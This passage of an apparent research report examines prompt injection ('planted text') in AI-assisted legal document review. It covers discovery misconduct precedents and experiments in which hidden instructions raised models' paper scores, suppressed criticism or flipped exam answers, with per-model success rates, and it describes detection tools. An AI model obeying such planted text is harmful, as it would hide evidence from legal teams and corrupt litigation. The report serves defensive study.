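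This effect can be large. Suppose parties make $N$ attempts and a share $s$ succeed. Let $a$ be the chance that anyone discovers a successful attempt and $b$ the chance that anyone discovers a failed one. The expected number of known successes is $Nsa$, and the expected number of known failures is $N(1-s)b$.

As an invented example, if half of 100 attempts succeeded, and 2% of the successes ($a$) and 40% of the failures ($b$) became public, the public record would contain about one success and 20 failures. Someone reading it would conclude that planted text works about 5% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. With only a handful of court cases so far, a record with no successes would be unsurprising both under these assumptions and if planted text almost never worked.

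Failed attempts also go uncounted if the model ignores the planted text and no person or program detects it. The known cases over-represent clumsy attempts, because more careful people are less likely to appear in the reports. Elliott, for example, was caught because of his white space.

Court filings at least leave a permanent record that people can search later. The Superior Court of Justice found its examples in files it already held. Sagin notes that Brazil's national repository held about 3.6 billion court documents as plain text by 2023, and argues that any future audit would easily expose hidden commands in them. In Connecticut, Koebler downloaded Elliott's filings from the court's website and found the text independently.

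Unlike filings, productions go to one opponent, often under an order that keeps them confidential and requires their return or destruction when the case ends. If a receiving party found planted text, the lawyers might resolve the matter by letter or use it as leverage in negotiations, and no judge would write about it. A firm that had already relied on a corrupted review would have to explain the problem to its client and would have good reason not to publicise it. Most of what is known about planted text in filings comes from failed attempts, but in discovery even those could stay hidden.

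Undercounting makes the absence of a reported discovery case weak evidence that none has occurred, but it doesn't show that any has. The record is equally consistent with any number of hidden successes, including zero. There may also be some overcounting, since a lawyer who denies planting a command may be telling the truth.

The résumé study avoids much of this problem because it counted hidden instructions across a whole collection, whether or not they had fooled anyone. Searching old productions the same way would give the first real estimate of how often parties plant text in discovery. Only law firms, their clients and the vendors that host the files could do this, and confidentiality orders may prevent them from looking at old cases or publishing what they find.

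## How parties have manipulated document productions without AI

There is no reported case of planted text in a discovery production, so the closest evidence on whether a litigant would try it comes from older kinds of discovery misconduct. Parties have overwhelmed opponents with irrelevant pages, stripped files of the information that makes them searchable, forged contracts, and left records open to tampering. Courts have examined several of these episodes in detail, with lawyers and forensic experts testifying under oath, so the record is much better than the one on planted text. It has the same bias, though, because it includes only people who were caught.

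### What Rule 34 requires

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 34 governs document requests in US federal courts. It lets the requesting party specify the form in which it wants electronic files, and lets the other side object and name a different form. Unless the parties agree or the court orders otherwise, Rule 34(b)(2)(E), which e-Discovery Team's *Rule 34* reproduces, then applies:

- A party must either produce documents as it keeps them in the usual course of business, or organise and label them to match the categories in the request.
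- If the request doesn't specify a form for electronic files, the party must produce them in the form in which it ordinarily maintains them or in a "reasonably usable" form.
- A party need not produce the same electronic information in more than one form.

Judges disagree about whether the duty to organise covers electronic files. According to K&L Gates (2014), a New Mexico federal court held in 2014 that it doesn't, because the word "documents" in the relevant clause excludes electronically stored information. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) describes a more recent ruling in which Judge Kim adopted the majority view that it does. Judge Kim reasoned that the duty is meant to stop parties from producing files in ways that make them hard for the other side to use.

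Both requirements of Rule 34(b)(2)(E) concern how documents are arranged and formatted. A labelled, fully searchable production could meet them and still contain planted text, so a court would have to rely on its sanctions powers and the ethics rules for lawyers to address it.

### Documents buried in volume

Lawyers call a huge and mostly irrelevant production a "document dump". One of the fullest accounts is a magistrate judge's July 2014 opinion in *Brown et al v. Tellermate Holdings Ltd. et al*, from the US District Court for the Southern District of Ohio. Tellermate fired Robert and Christine Brown from their sales jobs in August 2011, and they sued for age discrimination. Tellermate said their performance had been poor, so the Browns asked for documents evaluating their colleagues. By their count, they received about 20. In April 2013 the court ordered Tellermate to produce any others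 it had, and the company sent more than 50,000 pages.

Tellermate's lawyers had found those pages only by searching for salespeople's names and nicknames, including "Mike". One of the lawyers later testified that she was "hard pressed to say" the pages were responsive. By the Browns' estimate, the company also marked over 99% of them "Attorneys' Eyes Only", which stopped the Browns from reading them. The court had reserved that label for trade secrets and similarly sensitive material, but Tellermate also applied it to a picture of a baby.

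The Browns could see without forensic help that something was wrong with the production, but it was harder to tell why. At a three-day hearing, Tellermate's lawyer explained that she had only 21 days to comply and hadn't wanted to ask for more. The magistrate judge accepted that time pressure had affected the work and thought some over-marking might have been reasonable at first, but Tellermate never corrected it.

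In *Brown et al v. Tellermate Holdings Ltd. et al* (2015), the district judge found gross negligence and bad faith, and upheld an order that Tellermate and its former law firm pay the Browns' legal costs for the related motions. Three failures led to that award: the document dump, Tellermate's failure to preserve sales records, and its withholding of documents about an earlier discrimination claim. The judges objected to the dump because its pages were irrelevant and caused waste. Their criticism did not depend on any particular document hidden in it.

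Parties that persist can face much heavier penalties. In *Stooksbury v. Ross et al*, a racketeering suit in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee against a property developer and his companies, the plaintiff had to hire someone to go through thousands of immaterial pages to learn what the defendants had sent. A magistrate judge recommended a default ruling on liability. The district judge thought that too harsh for the moment, so he ordered the defendants to pay costs and gave them ten days to comply. By June 2013, a federal appeals court had upheld a default judgment against them, according to eDiscovery Daily Blog's *Default Judgment Sanction Upheld on Appeal*, which puts the document dump at 40,000 pages.

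A far larger production can go unpunished. K&L Gates' *Murphy v. Piper* summarises a 2018 decision from Minnesota, in a case where one side received almost 2.6 million pages a few weeks before scheduled depositions. The court imposed no sanction because the plaintiff had fought to keep the document requests broad.

In *Youngevity International, Corp. v. Smith et al* (2017), a case in the US District Court for the Southern District of California, the defendants complained that Youngevity had produced about 4.2 million pages without reviewing them and had marked every page for lawyers only. The magistrate judge ordered proper productions, but in a later ruling of the same name, the district judge cancelled an award of legal fees against the company.

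### Files without metadata or searchable text

Metadata is information about a file, such as its author, when it was last changed and where it was stored. A party that produces its emails as page images, without metadata or searchable text, has technically handed over every word, but the other side can't search the emails.

*Bray & Gillespie Management LLC v. Lexington Insurance Company* (2009), an order from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, concerns a production of this kind. Bray & Gillespie owned six resorts around Daytona Beach and wanted another $25 million from its insurer, Lexington, for hurricane damage in 2004. Lexington asked Bray & Gillespie for electronic files in native form (the format in which the company kept them) with their metadata intact, and Bray & Gillespie never objected.

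In March 2008 it sent a disc of 108,845 documents, mostly emails, as page images with no metadata. Lexington's lawyers didn't notice for weeks, because they had put off loading the disc while their IT department upgraded its software. Seven more discs followed on 30 April, with at least 721,331 pages in the same condition. Nobody could search the text, sort the emails by sender or date, or tell which attachment belonged to which email. The spreadsheets were close to illegible.

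When Lexington objected, a partner at Reed Smith, which by then represented Bray & Gillespie, said that the company had printed its emails and that its previous law firm had scanned the paper. If that were true, there would have been no metadata to produce. In fact, Bray & Gillespie had gathered the emails electronically in 2006, and the previous firm had loaded them into a database with their metadata. Reed Smith's lawyers could log in to that database at any time. They offered Lexington access, subject to the previous firm's consent, but Lexington's lawyer believed the printing story, assumed the database would be useless and declined.

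Reed Smith dropped the story two days before a hearing in June 2008. At the hearing, an expert witness for Lexington, Daryl Teshima, testified that the images on the discs came from a conversion program, which would have captured all the metadata automatically. The partner then told the court for the first time that the original files were on a hard drive. Reed Smith also blamed the previous firm for refusing to provide information. At a second hearing, a lawyer from that firm contradicted this, and Reed Smith's lead lawyer on the case could not name any refusal.

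Bray & Gillespie argued that the images were "reasonably usable". The magistrate judge rejected this, citing a 2006 note by the committee that drafts the federal rules. According to the note, a party that ordinarily keeps its files searchable should not produce them in a form that "removes or significantly degrades this feature".

The magistrate judge found that Reed Smith had acted in bad faith and ordered the firm and its lead lawyer to pay Lexington's legal costs on the motion, including the expert's fees. Bray & Gillespie had to hand over the database at its own expense. It did not have to pay Lexington's legal costs, because its outside lawyers had chosen the format. K&L Gates' *District Court Rejects Total Dismissal of Claims, Orders Partial Dismissal* (2010) reports that the court later dismissed part of Bray & Gillespie's case and imposed $75,000 in sanctions for other discovery violations.

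Most disputes about format have milder outcomes. K&L Gates' *Court Orders Defendant to Re-Produce Documents Previously Produced as TIFF Images* (2008) describes a 2008 case from the same Florida district in which the court only ordered the defendant to produce its files again in a searchable form or supply software to search them.

The problem persists. EDRM's *EEOC's Tenacious Pursuit of Discovery Bore Fruit* (2026) covers a May 2026 ruling in Kentucky involving the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal workplace discrimination law. The agency complained that an employer had produced only 22 emails in native form and almost everything else as PDFs, despite a court order on format. The employer replied that it had "attempted to comply".

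### Altered records

Alteration is harder to spot because the document looks normal. An examiner has to find a conflict between the document and something else, such as another copy or the file's metadata. Israel (2009) notes that metadata can include the names of earlier authors, the computer and server involved, comments, and sometimes original wording that an editor thought was gone. A memo dated March in a file created in October needs explaining, though the reason may be innocent, since copying a file can change some of its dates.

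This kind of checking depends on a surviving history, which was missing in the Tellermate case. The Browns also wanted records from the online database where Tellermate's salespeople logged customer contacts. The company's administrators could change or delete entries after the Browns had left. Tellermate took no steps to preserve the data, even though the Browns' lawyers had asked it to at the outset, and the database provider kept backups for only three to six months. The Browns' forensic expert could not tell whether anyone had altered the older entries.

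Nobody proved tampering, and the district judge noted that there was no evidence of material changes to the Browns' own accounts. He still barred Tellermate from using or mentioning the database records at trial. The magistrate judge had barred any evidence that the Browns lost their jobs over performance, but the district judge considered that ban too broad. He pointed out that the Browns could themselves testify about sales, and that they hadn't looked at their accounts in the year since gaining access.

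So a court may act on a record's unreliability without deciding whether anyone changed it. A party that found planted text but couldn't prove who wrote it might hope for similar treatment, but the court sanctioned Tellermate for failing to preserve evidence, and a party that produces a file containing planted text may have preserved everything.

### A forged contract

Paul Ceglia sued Mark Zuckerberg and Facebook in 2010, claiming that a contract Zuckerberg signed in 2003 entitled him to half of the company. According to Fortune (2014), a search of Ceglia's hard drive and other media turned up the two men's genuine contract from that period, which didn't mention Facebook. The Independent reports that Ceglia had emailed the genuine contract to a lawyer in March 2004.

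Magistrate Judge Leslie Foschio found clear and convincing evidence that Ceglia's version was a "recently created fabrication" and recommended dismissal, as TechCentral.ie's *Judge recommends dismissal of lawsuit against Facebook* reports. The court dismissed the case. Federal prosecutors charged Ceglia with mail and wire fraud, accusing him of doctoring, fabricating and destroying evidence. He pleaded not guilty.

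Like Facebook's experts, a law firm that had been considering whether to represent Ceglia found the forgery. Fortune's *Facebook's revenge in court* (2012) describes an April 2011 letter from a lawyer at the firm, Kasowitz Benson Torres & Friedman, which had examined Ceglia's hard drives itself and concluded that the contract was "fabricated". The firm withdrew, offered its experts to his other lawyers, and warned them that they might have a duty to tell the judge. Facebook later sued several firms that had represented Ceglia, but an appeals court dismissed the suit, according to ABA Journal's *Appeals court tosses suit against law firms that represented Ceglia*.

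Ceglia's entire claim rested on one document, which was worth a fortune if genuine, so everyone involved in the case had a reason to examine it. Planted text would more likely be in one file among many thousands, and the receiving party might have no particular reason to open that file.

### How planted text compares

The table sets planted text beside the older tactics. The entries for planted text are partly inference.

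| Tactic | Cost to the party doing it | Trace it leaves | Who has to cooperate | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document dump | Low, often less than a proper review | None in the files, but the volume is obvious | Usually the lawyers who approve the production | Easy: broad requests, little time |
| Degraded format | Low | Missing metadata and search, plain once someone loads the files | Lawyers and technical staff | Fairly easy: habit, or a misread agreement |
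| Altered record | Low for one file, higher if other copies exist | File history, backups, other copies; sometimes nothing | One person with access | Difficult once proved, though the culprit may be unclear |
| Fabricated document | High if it has to survive close examination | Traces on the forger's devices, conflict with genuine records | One person, plus lawyers who believe it | Very difficult |
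| Planted text | Low, with an uncertain result | The added words, in the receiving party's own copy | One person with access | Difficult for the text itself, easier for who wrote it |

The biggest difference between planted text and a document dump is that a dump is easier to pass off as innocent. A party that buries a document has still produced it, and can say that it was being thorough or that the other side asked for too much. That defence succeeded in the Minnesota case. Parties accused of degrading files have similar excuses. In a 2025 New York case that EDRM describes, a party accused of dumping unsearchable documents answered that it had used much the same format before without any complaint.

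Adding text to an existing record changes the evidence, and a party can't explain the addition by saying the request was broad. If the text is also addressed to a machine, it is hard to pass off as ordinary business writing. A better defence would be that the producing party didn't know about the text. This may well be true, because a lawyer can pass on an altered file without reading it closely, whereas Ceglia had to persuade lawyers to build a case on his altered file.

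Manipulation is also more likely to be exposed when more people are involved. The format dispute in Florida involved two large law firms, local counsel, in-house lawyers, technical staff and outside vendors, and testimony from the previous firm helped show that Reed Smith's account was false. One employee with access to a file could add text to it without telling anybody, leaving few likely witnesses and making the file the main evidence. The original hard drive helped settle the Florida dispute, and an earlier copy of a file could similarly reveal planted text if somebody thought to compare the two.

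Dumps and degraded formats are also easier to fix than planted text, because the receiving party knows it has a problem and the court can order a better production. Even so, Lexington needed almost a year and several court orders to deal with a defect that was obvious as soon as its lawyers loaded the discs. If a file contained planted text, the receiving party would have to get a clean copy and also find and redo any decisions it had based on the model's earlier answer.

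The older cases give mixed evidence about how often litigants would plant text. They show that lawyers at established firms will sometimes mislead an opponent and a judge over discovery, so the threat of professional discipline isn't a complete deterrent. But the lawyers' misconduct in these cases mostly consisted of withholding, delaying and giving false explanations. The proven forgery was a client's, and one law firm withdrew when it found out. The Brazilian courts fined lawyers for planting text, which weakens any suggestion from the older cases that it would come more often from a party or an employee than from counsel.

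AI review could also change parties' incentives. A document dump works by making review expensive, so it loses much of its value against a tool that reads every page cheaply. A party that wants a document to go unnoticed may then have more reason to try to mislead the tool. Degraded formats, however, may become more effective, because a tool that depends on extracted text cannot read a document until OCR has recovered the words.

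## Whether planted text changes a model's judgment

A party gains from planted text only if the text changes what the model reports. Researchers have measured this in tasks that resemble document review, such as rating scientific papers, answering simple exam questions and judging whether a passage answers a search query. The effects range from zero to more than 90% and differ widely between models and between sets of documents. None of these experiments tested responsiveness or privilege calls, so applying the results to litigation requires some justification.

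### Scientific papers

An AI reviewer of scientific papers does much the same job as a document review tool. It reads a document written by someone with a stake in the result, follows a separate set of instructions, and returns a score with written reasons.

In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, review 1,441 papers from two machine-learning conferences, ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. The model listed each paper's strengths and weaknesses and rated it on a scale up to 10. The researchers then planted text in the same papers and had the model review them again.

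A general request for a favourable review raised the average rating by only about 0.35 points, to 7.21, and hardly changed the topics in the written comments. More specific requests had much larger effects. GPT-5-mini had not given any paper a 10 before, but it did so in 30% of cases when the planted text included a request for that score. When the request was to hold back criticism, 30% of its reviews listed a single weakness. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, gave the top score in about 57% of cases and listed a single weakness in about 81%.

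The result on criticism is more relevant to discovery, because a party that has to hand over a damaging document would like the model to leave something out of its summary. Everything in that summary can be accurate, so checking its quotations against the document would not reveal the omission.

In the same experiment, the share of ICLR papers that got an 8 fell from 50% to 7% when the researchers themselves told GPT-5-mini to be a very strict reviewer. By a rough calculation from the published percentages, that lowered the average rating by about one point, nearly three times the effect of the general planted request. This is somewhat reassuring, because the user's instructions still had a large effect, and in document review the legal team writes them. But a rating that changes this much with the wording of the instructions is not very stable, even without an attack.

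*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up by several of the same researchers, shows that the effect of hidden instructions depends heavily on the model. The researchers tested 12 models on 898 papers from three conferences, with one general hidden instruction in each paper. They counted how many of the papers that a model had rated below 8 without the instruction rose to 8 or higher with it, which they treat as an acceptance-level score. The table gives the results for eight of the models.

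| Model | Release | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 94% | 92% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | April 2025 | 53% | 58% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 8% | 8% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.3% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0% | 8% | 4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | June 2025 | 69% | 71% | 65% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | December 2025 | 65% | 69% | 63% |
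| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 63% | 71% | 63% |

The effect of planted text on OpenAI's models has shrunk from overwhelming to slight in under two years. Google's smaller models show no such trend, and the May 2026 version did about as badly as the one from eleven months earlier. A vendor's assurance that its tool runs on a recent model therefore means little unless the vendor says which model.

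The measure somewhat exaggerates the gap between the two models. GPT-5.4 graded harshly, scoring at least 88% of the clean papers below 8, so many of them probably needed a large increase to reach 8. Gemini-3-Flash scored fewer than half below 8, and those probably needed less. A fairer comparison is the share of these papers whose score rose at all, which was about 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and roughly three-quarters for Gemini-3-Flash. The difference is still very large, and some of GPT-5.4's 9.5% may be ordinary variation between runs.

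Li and colleagues also argue that planted text softened the written criticism, even in resistant models. About a third of GPT-5.4's reviews and 39% of Claude Haiku 4.5's contained fewer negative remarks when the text was added. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two reviews of the same paper will rarely contain the same number of negative remarks, so many would have fewer by chance.

The table also shows that GPT-4o-mini's rate was 94% at one conference and 26% at another, although the planted text was the same. Differences in the papers and rating scales were apparently enough to cause the gap. If the rate can vary this much between two sets of machine-learning papers, neither figure is a good estimate for a company's emails.

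### Exam files

In *Too Easily Fooled?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) made four PDF files, each with one or two sums such as "1+2", and gave them to six models. The sums were so easy that a wrong answer would be hard to attribute to anything but the planted text. Some versions had no planted text, some had visible planted text, and some had hidden text.

GPT-4o, which Relativity's review tool used everywhere in mid-2025, followed the hidden text every time, even when the planted answer was not one of the options. The three models that reason at length before answering (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) never gave a planted wrong answer when the text was hidden, though two of them once declined to choose.

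Visible text misled more models than hidden text did. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, often followed the visible version but was unaffected by the hidden one. The software that opened the file may not have passed the hidden text to the model, in which case the result would reflect file handling more than the model's judgment. The researchers also gave the models screenshots of two of the files, and no model could read the hidden text. That fits Thomson Reuters' claim about tools that read only the visible page.

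GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly once the user's prompt told them to disregard misleading instructions in the file, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still made mistakes.

The tests are tiny, with about two dozen variations for some models and nine for the reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Flash also got some of the sums wrong with no planted text. The study is good evidence that hidden text could completely control a widely used model in 2025, but it can't be used to estimate how often this would happen on tasks more complicated than a sum.

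### Relevance judgments

Search engineers increasingly use language models instead of people to judge whether a passage answers a query. This task is the closest in form to document review, since the model compares a text with a description of what somebody is looking for and returns a grade.

*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models that were current in mid-2024. It used 129 queries and 4,222 passages that human assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had graded from 0 to 3. The better models agreed with the assessors about as well as people usually agree with each other, but most of them labelled too many passages relevant. The assessors had judged about 33% of the passages relevant, while Claude 3 Opus, for example, labelled 50% to 71% relevant, depending on the prompt.

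Many of the wrongly accepted passages contained the words of the query without answering it. To test whether the words alone were responsible, the researchers put queries into passages of random text. With the shortest of three prompts, GPT-4 rated about 26% of these passages perfectly relevant, though GPT-4o did much better.

They also tried adding text that vouched for the passage's relevance. The large models other than Cohere's Command-R+ made no errors on the nonsense passages and fairly few on real but irrelevant ones. GPT-4o resisted planted text in this test but was completely swayed by it in the exam files. The two tests used different versions of GPT-4o and different tasks, and a model that passes one test of this kind may fail another.

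Models can also misjudge relevance when nobody is trying to mislead them. In an experiment described in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), researchers lengthened passages while keeping their meaning. This raised the grades of barely relevant passages and sometimes lowered those of highly relevant ones. A lawyer who finds an important document with a low score therefore shouldn't assume that somebody planted text in it.

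The most recent of these experiments again found large effects. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, planted text in eight languages and tested two small models that anyone can download, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B. Without planted text, GPT-OSS overrated 22% of passages and Qwen 26%, compared with human judges. Instructions in English raised those rates to 69% and 54%. In the other seven languages, the rates were 18% to 38% for GPT-OSS, with no effect at the low end, and 31% to 62% for Qwen. Adding only the query's words had a smaller effect, with rates of 25% to 31% for GPT-OSS and 30% to 38% for Qwen.

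These models are much weaker than the best commercial ones, so the figures probably overstate the danger for a tool that runs on a leading model. The figures are more relevant to a firm that runs a small model on its own computers to keep client documents confidential.

Published defences have failed against attackers who adapt to them, as Vo and colleagues found with a filter that had worked well against simpler attempts.

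### What developers report about current models

AI developers now publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's testing, and the figures for 2026 are mostly low. Indirect injection succeeded an average of 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% of the time against the three versions of GPT-5.6, according to OpenAI's August update, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes. Direct injection succeeded about 0.05% of the time against the first version.

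The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, presents the model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in which the model operated a web browser. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

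Results from late 2025 were much worse, but they come from a different Gray Swan test, so they don't form a trend with the newer ones. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. Rivals including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had rates as high as 92%.

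If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 38% in ten attempts and more than 99% in 100 ($1 - 0.953^{100} \approx 0.992$). The measured rate for 100 attempts was only 63%, so repeated attempts apparently don't work against some targets. The first-attempt figure is the most useful for discovery because an opponent usually gets only one try at a document.

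The attack success rate for a single model can also vary widely with the setting. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate reached 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. Neither setting looks much like document review, so it's hard to say which figure a review tool would be closer to.

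Comparing companies is even harder because they use different tests and different kinds of documents, as VentureBeat found in June when it reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta publish about prompt injection. For Google's models, the outside results from Gray Swan and from Li and colleagues are more useful than any ranking based on the companies' own figures.

These tests also mostly measure whether an attacker can make an AI agent do something its user never asked for, such as sending data to a stranger, rather than whether planted text changes a model's judgment. Developers can train a model to treat such requests as suspicious, partly because they are unrelated to the task. Planted text meant to change a relevance score may be harder to recognise as an attack, because the model was already going to produce a score. A 3% success rate against agents therefore doesn't imply a 3%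 rate for scores. The results for GPT-5.4 as a paper reviewer are more encouraging, because the planted text in that case was aimed at the score and mostly failed.

Law firms also get these improvements late. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since the summer, but in late September Relativity's products were still running on models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. Hidden text completely controlled GPT-4o in the exam files. The range also includes GPT-5.1, which did worse than Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's test. However, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released before and after GPT-5.1, were fairly resistant as paper reviewers.

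### How far the results carry over to litigation

The main reason to expect similar effects in document review is that the model's whole task there, too, is to read text written by somebody who wants a particular answer. The effects also appeared in long papers and short passages, and in scores and written comments, so they don't seem to depend on one kind of document.

The standard analyses in review tools rate documents one at a time, which keeps an error in one document from spreading to others. Defenders of these tools can cite this among several differences from the systems tested, but it gives no reason to expect planted text to succeed less often in the document that contains it. The models that reviewed papers and judged relevance also took one document at a time, and planted text still worked on many of them.

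A second difference is that review tools have to support their ratings with quotations. The evidence on whether this helps is indirect. In tests by Alaofi and colleagues, GPT-4 was much harder to fool when given either of two longer prompts than when given the shortest one. Only one of the longer prompts asked for an explanation, so the extra detail may have mattered more than the request for reasons. If so, review tools should have an advantage, because a legal team's criteria can run to thousands of words and describe the case closely. Requiring quotations helps less when planted text lowers a score, because low scores usually come without quotations.

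A more serious difference is that nearly all of these experiments tested attempts to raise a score, because authors want good reviews and websites want to rank highly, whereas a party with a damaging document wants to lower its score. In principle a planted instruction could work in either direction, and the results on criticism show that some models will leave out unfavourable material in response to planted text. But the older relevance judges were biased towards judging documents relevant, and an attempt to lower a score would have to overcome that bias. Without a direct test, it isn't clear whether hiding a document is easier or harder than promoting one.

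Planted text that raises scores would also do some harm. If it made a review tool accept thousands of trivial documents, the receiving party would have to pay people to read them, much as it would after a document dump. Those readers would probably notice the planted text, though.

Researchers have studied summaries less than scores. *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025) describes a collection of 141 clean web pages and 141 altered ones, built to test whether planted text changes a model's summary. Zhu and colleagues and Li and colleagues also compared clean and altered versions of papers. With this design, any consistent difference between the two versions' results must come from the planted text. The same design would work with documents from a closed case and a legal team's real criteria.

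Until somebody does that, the range of plausible rates is very wide. Suppose an opponent planted text in ten important documents, and the rates for raising a paper's score also applied to lowering a document's score. A tool as resistant as GPT-5.4 would misjudge about one of the ten, while one as vulnerable as Gemini-3-Flash would misjudge seven or eight. The receiving party's choice of model could therefore matter more than anything the opponent does.

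### Why a random sample can miss the damage

If only a handful of documents are altered, a random sample, the usual check on a review tool, will probably include none of them. They would also barely affect the overall accuracy figures.

In a hypothetical production of 100,000 documents, 5,000 are relevant. The tool marks 6,000 as relevant and is right about 4,000 of them, so it misses 1,000. Planted text then makes it miss ten more, which are the ten most damaging documents in the case.

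| Measure | Without planted text | With ten documents hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80.0% | 79.8% |
| Precision | 66.7% | 66.6% |
| Elusion | 1.06% | 1.07% |
| Overall accuracy | 97.00% | 96.99% |

No realistic sample could detect changes this small. A random sample of 1,500 documents would contain about 75 relevant ones, so the estimate of recall would have a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points, while the hidden documents change recall by only 0.2 points. The legal team would correctly conclude that the tool finds about 80% of the relevant documents, but would still miss the evidence that might have won the case.

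The team would have to read about 26,000 documents to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the ten, or 95,000 if there were only one. Even if it saw one, the team could mistake the planted error for one of the tool's 3,000 ordinary errors, about 45 of which would turn up in a sample of 1,500.

Alaofi and colleagues found a similar problem. Models that agreed better with human assessors were generally harder to fool, but the relationship was loose. The correlation between agreement and the size of the errors was about −0.68 when the researchers added query words and −0.58 when they added text vouching for the passage. Squaring those figures suggests that agreement accounts for somewhat under half of the variation in error size in the first test and about a third in the second. With the shortest prompt, models agreed well with the assessors but were much easier to fool. The researchers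 concluded that overall agreement can hide important patterns of failure, and recommended testing directly for the failure in question.

Sampling does protect against planted text used on a large scale. If planted text had hidden 1,000 relevant documents in the same production, recall would have dropped from 80% to 60%. A sample of 1,500 would probably have revealed a problem, and the team would have looked for the cause. But an opponent who wants to hide a handful of emails doesn't need to alter 1,000 files.

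## Finding planted text in a production

A random sample will usually miss ten altered documents in a production of 100,000, so a legal team that wants to find them has to search for planted text directly. It can compare what a person sees on the page with the text that goes to the model, run a program that screens the text for instructions, or check the model's answers against the documents. All of these take time because somebody has to read the flagged files, most of which will probably contain no planted text.

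### Comparing the page with the extracted text

Hidden text leaves a mismatch that software can look for, because the words are in the extracted text but not on the page. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, describes a free tool that uses this mismatch. It works in five steps:

1. It splits a document into blocks of text and looks in each block for wording that resembles an instruction to a language model.
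2. When a block looks suspicious, it makes an image of the smallest part of the page that the block occupies.
3. It runs OCR on the image to get the words that are visible there.
4. It lists the words that are in the stored text but missing from the OCR result.
5. It raises an alarm only if the missing words overlap with the suspicious wording.

The method doesn't depend on how somebody hid the text, since any way of hiding it should produce the same mismatch. Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, first tried the tool on 26 purpose-made documents with text hidden in a range of ways, and it caught all of them.

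Murray then ran the tool on 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. It flagged three, all false alarms caused by OCR errors, for a false positive rate (the share of clean documents wrongly flagged) of about 0.092%. Because there were only three false alarms, the true rate for similar papers could plausibly be from 0.02% to 0.27%. In a separate set of 119 real documents, mostly CVs and preprints, the tool flagged all 113 with hidden instructions and did not flag the six with visible instructions.

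The perfect score on the 113 documents probably overstates the tool's accuracy, because Murray found many of them by searching the web for stock phrases, and the tool's first step compares text with a list of similar phrases. The tool found no hidden instructions in the conference papers, although the organisers had reported them in some accepted papers. The authors may have removed the instructions before publication, or the tool may have missed them.

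The tool took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop. At that rate, one laptop would need 79 days to check 100,000 documents, but 50 machines could finish in under two days, and most emails are much shorter than a scientific paper. File types are a harder problem than speed, because the prototype handles PDFs and web pages, and other formats need conversion first. A spreadsheet or chat export has no fixed page, so the legal team would have to decide what counts as visible.

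*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which found hidden text in about 1% of 196,682 résumés, used a broader version of the same comparison. One detector used a model that can read images to compare the rendered pages with the extracted text. The model listed anything that was in the text but not on the pages, and judged whether somebody had hidden it on purpose. A second detector picked out candidates by the text's appearance, and a language model then judged each one. Both detectors identify the suspect passage, which makes a flag much quicker to check.

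More than 90% of the hidden passages contained no instruction, only material such as lists of skills and invented experience. Hidden instructions therefore appeared in fewer than about one résumé in 1,000, and the 1% figure mostly measures concealed keywords. The closest equivalent in a lawsuit is a hidden false statement. A full comparison of page and text can find such statements, but a tool that looks for instructions first isn't designed to. The full comparison costs more because it has to process every page.

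Neither version helps find planted text in plain view, because the page and the extracted text agree. In *ResumeShield* (2026), another test on résumés, the detector found 94.4% of the planted text with no false alarms, and everything it missed was visible. Someone who plants text therefore risks discovery whether they hide it or not, since software can detect hidden text and anyone who opens the file can see visible text, although in a large production nobody may open it.

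### Whether OCR reads invisible text

Thomson Reuters says that OCR doesn't pick up text people can't see, which would make a tool that uses OCR safe from hidden text, but Bush and Gray say that OCR does pick up such text.

Thomson Reuters is right about OCR itself. OCR works on a picture of the page, and white words on a white background leave nothing in the picture to read. Very faint text is a small exception. Murray found that OCR can sometimes read text that a person would not notice, and the tool blurs low-contrast areas to compensate.

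However, a product that "uses OCR" may not run it on every page. *Advanced features*, part of the manual for OCRmyPDF, a free program that makes PDFs searchable, describes several settings for pages that already contain text. By default, the program stops when it finds such a page. Another setting skips OCR for that page and copies it unchanged, including anything hidden in it. A third converts every page to an image, which removes the hidden text, and then runs OCR on the image.

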